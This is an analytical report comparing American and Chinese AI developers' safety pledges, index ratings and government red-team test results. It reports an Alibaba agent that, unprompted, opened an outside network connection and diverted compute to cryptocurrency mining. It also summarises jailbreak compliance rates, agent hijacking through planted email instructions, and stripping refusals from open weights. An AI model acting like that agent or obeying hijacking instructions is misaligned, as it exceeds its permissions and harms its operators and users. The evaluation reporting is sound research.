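Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause by mid-2026. Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that requirement. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

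Anthropic gives several reasons. The thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A longer laboratory study also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the federal government had become more interested in competitiveness. Some of the safeguards that future models might need were also more than any single company could provide. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

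An Anthropic executive told TIME that there was no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

The difficulty of measuring risk explains why Anthropic wanted to replace a simple trigger, but it doesn't justify dropping the pause, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could also wait until it can. Competition explains the decision better. Anthropic was in much the same position as the British Columbia pulp mill that gave up chlorine at great expense and then went back to using some. A law could solve this problem among American companies by binding all of them, but it wouldn't bind their Chinese rivals unless it also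 covered models sold in the United States.

The index's reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost" and said they had undermined safety frameworks generally. Zhang and colleagues report that METR's policy director worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider every such promise by an AI company worthless.

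Anthropic did add new commitments. It will publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a list of safety goals against which it will publicly grade itself. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Any company already has that freedom, though, and the old promise mattered because it was supposed to hold even when pausing was expensive.

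SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent the change, because it lets developers revise their frameworks. Anthropic also maintains a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. The Seoul text likewise lets signatories change their approach if they explain why. Anthropic explained its change, but the new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks the company can't control.

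Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each statement is conditional on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that others can verify. None of the companies has offered to go first or said what would trigger a pause.

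Chinese companies have made no comparable retreat, but most of them had no such commitment to abandon, since the alliance's pledge never included a promise to stop. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI did accept the Seoul clause, but they never published the thresholds that would bring it into effect. Counting broken promises would therefore favor the companies that promised least.

### Chinese safety work outside the pledges

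Pledges are also a poor guide to what Chinese companies do. Moonshot signed neither set of pledges, yet an October 2026 issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered efforts to curb cyber offence in its Kimi models. Another issue that month described how DeepSeek deals with reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. DeepSeek's unpublished tests for frontier risks reportedly cover self-replication and cyber attacks.

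Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Just nine models had results available by launch day.

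These figures show how little an outsider can learn about most Chinese models from their developers. They don't show that companies broke the Chinese alliance's pledge, which requires them to test models before release but not to publish the results. The figures don't cover private testing, and they include several years before the pledge existed. Many of the 857 are probably small models or minor variants, for which nobody would expect a full report. There is no matching count for American companies.

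ByteDance has made the largest visible investment. In August 2026 it reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety (TechNode, *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department*, 2026). In October its AI research unit, Seed, set up a separate department, Alignment & Preparedness, whose remit includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The alliance's pledge mentions none of these. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites a report that no other Chinese frontier laboratory had such a department.

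Seed began recruiting ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. It promised the team computing power comparable to what the teams building its frontier models get, and said it would seek independent testing, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). The department absorbed Seed's existing Responsible AI team and part of its chatbot team.

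Regulation may be part of the reason. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidance on agents that calls for limits on their behaviour, detection of attacks and outside testing, which all overlap with the department's work. But Zheng, in *字节Seed单设安全部门*, argues that regulation alone can't explain the reorganisation. Seed's newer models carry out tasks with other software, where a mistake can do more damage than a bad answer, and business customers want to know that an agent will stay within its permissions. Seed says safety will determine whether it can deploy models at scale.

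ByteDance has not disclosed whether the department takes part in release decisions, or whether it can demand more tests or suspend a feature. If the department lacks these powers, the company could release a model even after its researchers find a serious danger.

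## What ratings of companies show

On average, American AI companies score well above Chinese ones in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Most of that lead comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from subjects that experts graded mainly on published documents. Companies from the two countries score almost the same on the harm their AI products already cause.

### How the AI Safety Index works

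The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from research papers, company policies, news reports and model cards, which are the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and tests. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

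The Risk Assessment domain covers tests for dangerous capabilities, including those run by outsiders. Safety Frameworks covers companies' published plans for frontier risks. Governance and Accountability covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Information Sharing covers what a company discloses, which voluntary agreements it joins and how it lobbies. Existential Safety covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Current Harms includes benchmark tests of the models, privacy, the labelling of AI content, military work and serious incidents.

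The table gives the overall scores in the last two editions and shows which companies answered the survey.

| Company | Country | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered survey (December, July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes, yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes, yes |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes, yes |
| Meta | US | 1.10 | 1.32 | No, yes |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes, yes |
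| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | No, no |
| xAI | US | 1.17 | 0.65 | Yes, no |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | No, no |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | 0.33 | Not graded, no |

The method isn't precise enough to justify scores with two decimal places, so Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba means nothing. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs. They are more useful for judging how a company governs itself.

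### How much of the difference goes with country

In the July scores, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. The gap of 1.04 points is about one full letter grade. This comparison leaves out Mistral.

Differences between the two countries' averages make up 43% of the variance in the eight companies' scores, and the other 57% is variation within countries. The average of all eight scores is 1.39, and the squared differences between each company's score and that average add up to 4.72. Replacing each company's score with its country's average lowers the total to 2.04, which is 43% of 4.72.

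Country accounts for 43% of the variation in the companies' scores, which is more than chance would usually produce. If the five American and three Chinese labels were assigned at random, country would account for 14% on average. For the pulp mills that Kagan and colleagues studied, jurisdiction accounted for 26% of the variation in pollution, about what chance would produce. So nationality predicts an AI company's score on this index better than jurisdiction predicted a mill's pollution.

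A company's country is a rough guide to its rating, mostly because the American companies differ so much. Anthropic and xAI are 2.01 points apart, nearly twice the gap between the two national averages. The American companies account for about 96% of the within-country variation, while the Chinese companies all have similar scores near the bottom of the scale. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the American average would be 0.99, only a quarter of a point above the Chinese average.

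Another way to judge the gap is to calculate how often it would arise by chance. There are 56 ways to pick three companies from these eight. The three Chinese companies' scores add up to 2.22, and only two other groups have totals that low. Both include xAI and DeepSeek, with either Alibaba or Z.ai as the third company. Three companies picked at random would therefore score this low in 3 cases out of 56, or 5.4%. Two more groups lead the remaining companies by at least as much as the Chinese group trails, so a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in 5 cases out of 56, or 8.9%.

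These percentages are only an illustration, not the results of a proper statistical test. A test of this kind needs labels assigned at random, as in a medical trial, or companies sampled at random from a larger group. AI companies' nationalities were not randomly assigned, and the institute chose its companies deliberately, mainly for the capability of their models. It kept DeepSeek, which had no model in the top ten at the time, because of its continued research. The scores also aren't independent, since the same panel graded every company.

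There are so few companies that a single one can change the result a great deal. Leaving out xAI raises the between-country share from 43% to 74%, because the four remaining American companies all outscore every Chinese one. Keeping xAI and adding a hypothetical fourth Chinese company with a score of 2.0, about the same as Google DeepMind's, would lower the share to 23%. Even if the 43% figure were reliable, it would reflect everything that goes with nationality, including money and experience as well as law.

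### Different measures, different gaps

The size of the gap also depends on what the index measures. In June 2026 all five American companies had a published safety framework and none of the three Chinese companies did, so country accounted for all of the variation on that measure. Counting DeepSeek's December policy as a framework lowers that share to 56%.

The next table shows the average grade in each domain, using the institute's number for each letter grade. The averages are rough and tend to be too low, because the index appears to round scores down. An F can stand for anything from 0 to nearly 0.7, so the zeros in the Chinese column are probably too low.

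| Domain | American average | Chinese average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Information Sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Existential Safety | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Current Harms | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

In the Current Harms domain, country accounts for less than 1% of the variance, so this domain alone gives no reason to claim a difference between the two countries. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C-, below Anthropic's B- and the Cs of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but above Meta's D- and xAI's F. DeepSeek received a D-.

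Serious incidents lowered the grades of xAI and Meta, the two lowest-rated American companies. The experts criticised xAI because its Grok chatbot had produced sexualised images of real people. Researchers estimated that it produced about three million in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 depicting children. Meta's grading sheet describes a New Mexico jury's finding that the company had endangered children and misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, for which it must pay $375 million. That verdict was about Meta's platforms in general, so it is a loose measure of how Meta handles AI. The sheet also had no results for Meta's current model on any of the four benchmark collections, so the experts had less evidence about the model itself.

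Alibaba also had an incident during training, when one of its AI agents opened a connection from the company's cloud to an outside address without any instruction, and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall flagged the activity, its researchers described it in a paper, and the experts credited the company with handling it properly. Alibaba's model also did better on the benchmarks than the experts had expected.

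Of the six domains, Current Harms depends most on what products have done, while the other five depend more on what companies have written down. Those five still matter, since a company can have few known incidents because its models are less capable or because nobody has misused them yet. Tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to catch problems before they cause incidents, so the Risk Assessment gap would matter a great deal if it reflected real differences in testing.

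### Bias in document-based ratings

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, can't verify companies' claims, and has difficulty separating poor transparency from poor practice. In the Risk Assessment evidence, the entries for DeepSeek and Alibaba on biological, chemical and cyber risks are just "Not Mentioned". For Z.ai, the sheet lists a score on a benchmark for finding software flaws, but Z.ai had published it as a measure of ability, not as part of a risk assessment. All three companies received an F. DeepSeek reportedly ran tests that it didn't publish, so its F may partly reflect secrecy.

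California's rules require companies to publish the documents, while a Chinese security assessment goes to officials, so two companies could do the same amount of testing and leave very different public records. But Chinese assessments focus on content, so publishing them probably would not have raised grades for frontier risks much.

Four of the five American companies answered the survey in July 2026, but only one of the three Chinese companies did. In both editions, the companies that didn't answer ranked below all those that did. Whether a company answered statistically accounts for 54% of the variance in July's scores, more than nationality does.

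This must be partly because companies with more to show are more willing to answer, but the survey itself can also raise a grade. Taking part is one of the index's indicators, and 16 of the questions are about whistleblowing policies, which companies often keep private. Meta started answering in July and its governance grade rose from a D to a D+, while xAI stopped answering and its grade fell from a D to an F. But both companies also changed in other ways. Meta, for example, published a detailed safety report on its new model. Z.ai's governance grade also fell from a D to an F, even though it answered both times.

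The evidence sheets also seem to list some survey answers under the wrong company. Answers about emergency drills and the ability to quickly withdraw a model appear under Alibaba, which didn't take part in the survey. They probably belong to Z.ai, whose incident response is praised elsewhere in the index. An expert who relied on the sheet might have given Alibaba credit for another company's precautions.

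Many of the indicators come from Western practice. Companies can gain credit for publishing a safety framework, signing the Seoul commitments or the European code of practice, reporting to a G7 process on AI, and taking constructive public positions on safety laws. China isn't in the G7, and a Chinese company that wants to influence a rule is more likely to join a standards committee than to testify in public. No indicator specifically covers the Chinese alliance's pledge, although the experts gave some credit for signing safety commitments. Only one of the seven experts, Yi Zeng of Renmin University, works in China.

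An indicator can have Western origins and still be fair. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, failing to test it is equally dangerous in Hangzhou and San Francisco. xAI and Mistral also do badly on these indicators, so being Western is not enough to score well. Western bias is a stronger objection to indicators that give credit for a particular way of showing good conduct, such as joining a voluntary scheme, than to those that measure whether a company did something useful.

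To address this problem, the institute gave the experts a summary of Chinese law and standards, with notes for each domain. The summary warns that it isn't obvious whether a company's voluntary promises, which are common in America, are more likely to affect its conduct than draft laws and standards not yet in force, which are common in China. It adds that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because their government expects other things of them.

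A draft standard from Shanghai shows how difficult this is to grade. It lists deception, self-replication and help with biological and chemical weapons among the dangerous abilities of large models, but its clause on what developers should test covers only help with cyber attacks. An expert could treat the draft as a sign that Chinese companies are preparing to test for these dangers, or could give no credit until one of them publishes a result. The index left that choice to each expert. Both approaches are defensible, but neither shows what the companies have done.

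Some biases probably help the Chinese companies. The index marks all three as labelling AI-generated text and images because Chinese law requires it. Google is the only American company that gets the same mark for text. Yet ByteDance's labelling failures show that a legal duty doesn't guarantee compliance. Incidents involving American companies may also be easier to find. The record for OpenAI and Google includes several lawsuits from the families of people who died after using chatbots, while the record for Chinese companies has nothing similar. Chinese chatbots may be safer for vulnerable users, but Chinese families also have fewer chances to sue and get their cases reported.

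The institute isn't neutral about regulation. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that a lack of regulation had let competition override safety precautions. The outside experts assign the grades, which limits the institute's influence, but its staff choose the indicators and the evidence. The scores don't fit Tegmark's explanation neatly. Mistral came last despite working under European law, and the three more heavily regulated Chinese companies all scored below Meta.

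### The December 2025 edition

Repeating the calculation on the previous edition gives a similar result. The American companies averaged 1.87 and the Chinese companies 1.04. Country accounted for 39% of the variance, and 2 of the 56 possible groups of three companies scored as low as the Chinese group. The two results aren't independent, because the companies were the same and six of the experts graded both editions.

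The lower half of the ranking was much closer then, with only 0.19 points between xAI in fourth place and Alibaba in last. The Independent reported that American companies had the best marks and Chinese companies the lowest, which was accurate about the two ends of the list, but Z.ai scored 1.12, just ahead of Meta's 1.10.

By July the gap between the national averages had grown from 0.83 to 1.04 points, mainly because the Chinese scores fell. In Risk Assessment, Z.ai went from a D+ to an F, and DeepSeek and Alibaba went from a D to an F, but Z.ai and Alibaba both improved in Current Harms. The lower scores do not establish that Chinese companies had become more careless about testing, because two experts had left the panel and a new one had joined, the companies had released new models, and American companies had published more. With absolute grades and no fixed weights, a company can also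 lose marks simply because the experts now expect more.

The December edition said that China's binding rules on labelling and incident reporting, along with its technical standards for managing risk, gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators. The experts praised several practices that Chinese law requires. But the Future of Life Institute gave none of the three Chinese companies an overall grade above a D.

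The claim is plausible, since officials can enforce a legal duty to label AI output but can't enforce a voluntary promise. However, the claim applies to only a few of the index's indicators, and it describes what the law requires more than what companies do. The July edition doesn't repeat it among its key findings, which instead call inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". By then, California's law also required large American developers to report serious incidents, so part of the Chinese advantage had gone.

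### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Another group of researchers found a much smaller national difference. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) graded how much developers disclose about their models. It used 100 indicators, worth one point each, on subjects such as training data, the model's basic properties and how people use it. The index covered 13 companies and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

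Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave DeepSeek a score of 32, Alibaba 26 and xAI 14. AIgazine lists the index's scores for the other American companies that the Future of Life Institute also grades: 46 for Anthropic, 41 for Google, 35 for OpenAI and 31 for Meta. The five American companies average 33 and the two Chinese ones 29, though DeepSeek scored higher than Meta and xAI. Country accounts for about 4% of the variance among the seven scores, less than the 17% it would account for on average if the country labels were assigned at random.

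The nine American companies in the full index have a higher average than the four from elsewhere. Much of that lead comes from IBM, which scored 95, and the business software company Writer, which scored 72. Neither is among the frontier developers in the Future of Life Institute's ranking. The two lowest scores also belong to American companies, xAI and the image company Midjourney, which both scored 14. The regional gap comes from what companies disclose after release, such as data on the usage and effects of their models. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest.

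Other disclosures show little sign of a national divide. Google, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. According to Stanford HAI, ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China.

This index is also missing replies from some companies. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted reports about themselves, while the researchers had to compile the reports for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic and xAI. The effect on this index's scores isn't obvious, because Anthropic scored highest of the seven without submitting a report. Developers of open-weight models also scored higher on average than those that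 keep their weights private, which may have helped the two Chinese companies.

The Transparency Index measures disclosure, not safety. A company could disclose its model's size and energy use without ever testing the model for dangerous capabilities. But the index does weaken the idea that Chinese companies score badly on other ratings because they are secretive about everything. DeepSeek discloses about as much as OpenAI and Meta overall, and its low marks in the Safety Index are for a narrower set of subjects, especially its tests and plans for frontier risks.

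### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, rated only companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* scores 12 of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%.

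No Chinese company appears in the ranking, because none had published a framework. Giving each a zero would produce a clear national gap but hide how little some of the published frameworks contain. For example, xAI scored only 5% for its plans to reduce risks. A framework that combined the 12 companies' best answers to each criterion would score 51%, so the leading American companies are also far from the standard.

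Scores varied among the companies from outside the United States. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, although SaferAI had helped write its framework. Naver, from South Korea, scored 10% and Cohere, from Canada, 8%.

SaferAI's results are also not an independent check on the Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for the index's Safety Frameworks domain and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though the institute's own experts assign the grades. The two ratings can still rank companies differently. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework made more explicit commitments, while the Safety Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead overall. A third rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Because raters disagree on the order of two large American companies, a small difference between an American company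 and a Chinese one deserves little weight.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was well designed or whether the company kept it. Their scores would therefore be too low for a company that has careful internal practices but documents little, and too high for one that ignores its detailed promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card after promising in its framework to share evaluation results.

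The ratings also go out of date quickly. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, before the company removed its promise to pause. With DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, SaferAI has a Chinese framework to score on the same criteria. That score would be more informative than the zero DeepSeek would have received before it had a policy.

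## What tests of the models show

Outsiders can test a released model by sending it requests and recording the answers, without relying on what its developer publishes. This matters most for Chinese models, whose developers rarely publish safety results.

In most published comparisons, Chinese models help with dangerous requests more readily than the leading American ones, and they repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions more often. But models from the same country vary widely, and the most detailed comparison tested American models with their safety filters on and Chinese models without any.

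### American government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results.

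In one test, CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests along with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

Another test covered agent hijacking, in which an agent follows an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The attacker might plant these instructions in an email that the agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

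Nine months later, a model from another Chinese company did much better on similar tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used 30 requests for help with cyber attacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It also resisted the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones.

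GLM-5.2 was less cautious when a request looked like ordinary technical work. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and it never refused. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of the ten about 6% of the time. Willingness to write exploits isn't necessarily a fault, because security researchers also write them to prove that a flaw is serious, but a criminal who leaves out the motive will get the same help.

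The gap between Chinese and American models was clearer in biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American models. This agrees with the earlier finding that Kimi K2.5 refuses requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models. However, CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that gave long but wrong answers would look as dangerous as one that gave correct ones.

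CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or carry out attacks. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, so the test doesn't show whether the public versions would have refused.

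A weak safeguard is more dangerous on a more capable model. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders. In tests by the security firm Irregular, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had not seen an open model do better. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.

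The table shows CAISI's main results on misuse, hijacking and political content, including a December 2025 test of Kimi K2 Thinking. The last column gives the share of the party's talking points that a model agreed with when CAISI questioned it in Chinese.

| Model and date of results | Misuse | Agent hijacking | Party talking points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (September 2025; talking points December 2025) | Responded to 94% of openly malicious requests with a jailbreak (American models: 8%) | 12 times as likely as leading American models | About 26% |
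| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Not reported | Not reported | About 26% |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused to write exploits | Withstood public attacks | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Safeguards did not prevent exploit writing or simulated attacks | Not reported | Not reported |

CAISI has a stake in these results. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the DeepSeek tests showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre has since changed its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre's tasks include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. These aims could easily affect which models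 the centre tests and which results it emphasises.

They are less likely to have distorted the individual numbers. CAISI describes its methods in some detail and has also published results that favour Chinese companies, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. In May, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, after reporting the year before that DeepSeek's models cost more. However, CAISI keeps its test questions on cyber attacks and biology private so that developers can't train their models on them, which also means outsiders can't repeat the tests.

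### Bare weights and filtered services

Companies protect a model mainly by training it to refuse certain requests, and they can also add separate filters, such as Anthropic's classifiers. The filters run on the company's servers, so someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the refusals, which are trained into the weights. That person can also remove the refusals by altering the weights.

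For the misuse and hijacking tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as the public gets them, with filters on, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers with no filters added. It did not test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services, and it acknowledged that doing so might give different results, especially for safeguards. CAISI also ran the weights itself in its 2025 DeepSeek tests, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Some of the gap between the countries may therefore come from the filters rather than from how well each company trained its model.

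Testing only a model's downloaded weights can miss other safeguards, as the case of GLM-5.3 suggests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai used the two weeks before it released the weights to test and strengthen its controls. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying an open release. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring presumably run on Z.ai's servers. If so, a test of the downloaded weights would measure only the effect of the training.

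Whether CAISI's method is fair depends on the question. Testing GLM-5.2 without filters is the right way to find out what a criminal could do with it, because anyone can download the model and run it that way. If anything, the test understates this risk, because CAISI left in place the trained refusals that a criminal could remove. But a comparison of how carefully two companies protect their customers should test both services with filters on, and a comparison of how well they trained their models should test both with filters off.

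OpenAI's gpt-oss also has open weights, so its results can partly test whether filters explain the gap with DeepSeek. TechRepublic reports that the American models in the 2025 tests complied with harmful requests in 5% to 12% of cases. If that range includes gpt-oss, filters can't explain most of the gap, and OpenAI had trained its open model to refuse far more reliably than DeepSeek's. NIST's announcement gives only a combined figure for the American models, so it doesn't show whether gpt-oss falls in that range.

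### Two meanings of a safe model

A tester can call a model safe because it refuses to help with a weapon or because it avoids political statements that the government forbids. GB/T 45654-2025 uses a single mark for all types of risk, so a pass is weak evidence that a model does either.

DeepSeek's R1-0528 would rank among the safest models if safety meant keeping to the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but among the least safe if it meant refusing to help with crime. In a December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. CAISI asks a model questions about politically sensitive subjects and counts how many of the party's talking points its answers agree with. In Chinese, R1-0528's answers agreed with about 26% of them. The model also responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a jailbreak.

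CAISI treats a high talking-points score as a defect, whereas a Chinese official might be content with some of the same answers. The official could still fail the model for the other 74% if the law required it to follow the party's line there. The score is therefore not a Chinese safety test, and the example shows only that strict political control and weak protection against misuse can exist in the same model.

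Comparing languages gives better evidence that Chinese rules affect political answers. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and was even less censored in Spanish and Arabic. These figures come from one model, so differences between companies in money, computing power or experience can't explain the gap. The pattern fits China's rules, which cover services offered to the public in China, where most people write to chatbots in Chinese.

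Moonshot may not have produced the difference deliberately. Much Chinese-language text has passed through state censorship, and a model trained on it could pick up official positions without any effort by the company. In that case, Chinese rules would still have affected the model, but through decades of control over publishing and the internet rather than the filing procedure for chatbots.

CAISI's comparison of languages did not cover weapons or cyber attacks. A model could refuse a dangerous question in English but answer it in Chinese, or the reverse. Until researchers run the same misuse test in both languages, results in one may not show how the model responds in the other.

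### The Chinese academy's tests

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has found weaknesses in Chinese models too. In July 2025 it released safety evaluations of 15 models, which ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes as tests of coding models. Nine belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family, four to Zhipu's GLM family and two to DeepSeek. The academy rated two models high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable", the best category.

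Eleven of the 15 models were therefore medium or high risk. The academy's results are mostly anonymous, but at least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been medium or high risk, because Zhipu and DeepSeek had only six models between them.

The academy has reasons to be lenient with Chinese companies. Its parent ministry promotes the AI industry, and the academy relies on the China AI Industry Alliance to persuade companies to take part. For its 2026 round, the academy invited companies to register their models and planned to issue certificates as well as publish results. Four people from the academy, the alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security wrote its 2025 governance report, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

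An organisation with these ties has little reason to exaggerate the faults of Chinese models, which makes the poor ratings more believable, but it has some reason to find problems, since they justify further testing. The ratings can't show whether Chinese models are worse than American ones, because the academy tested no American models in that round.

The academy has also tested models for hallucination and sensitive content. An early 2025 update to its safety benchmark reported only on hallucination, or giving false information as fact. In the hallucination results it later published, all 15 models did this more than 10% of the time. Working with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, the academy found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning involved "sensitive categories", which it called a new kind of content security risk. This test counted sensitive material even in the reasoning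 before an answer, whereas CAISI's misuse tests measured what a model would do for an attacker.

One of the academy's other results was closer to CAISI's findings on jailbreaks. A Chinese reasoning model, which the academy did not name, produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to elicit it. Testers from both governments thus found that some Chinese models of 2025 could easily be induced to give harmful responses, though they used different questions and may not have tested the same models.

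### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform runs the same tests on models from both countries. It covers 15 leading developers and four subjects: cyber attacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia scores each model's capabilities and safeguards, and publishes a risk index for each subject.

The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found large differences within each country. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in all four subjects. The risk index rose sharply for xAI's Grok models in loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan models in biology. The indices for three other Chinese model families, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, rose at first and then fell for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

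Concordia also tested the models' defences against 31 jailbreak methods. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. Of the models tested, 40% scored above 80 and 20% below 60. This looks more like a gap between two American companies and everyone else than between the United States and China. A few companies also account for most of the American lead in the AI Safety Index.

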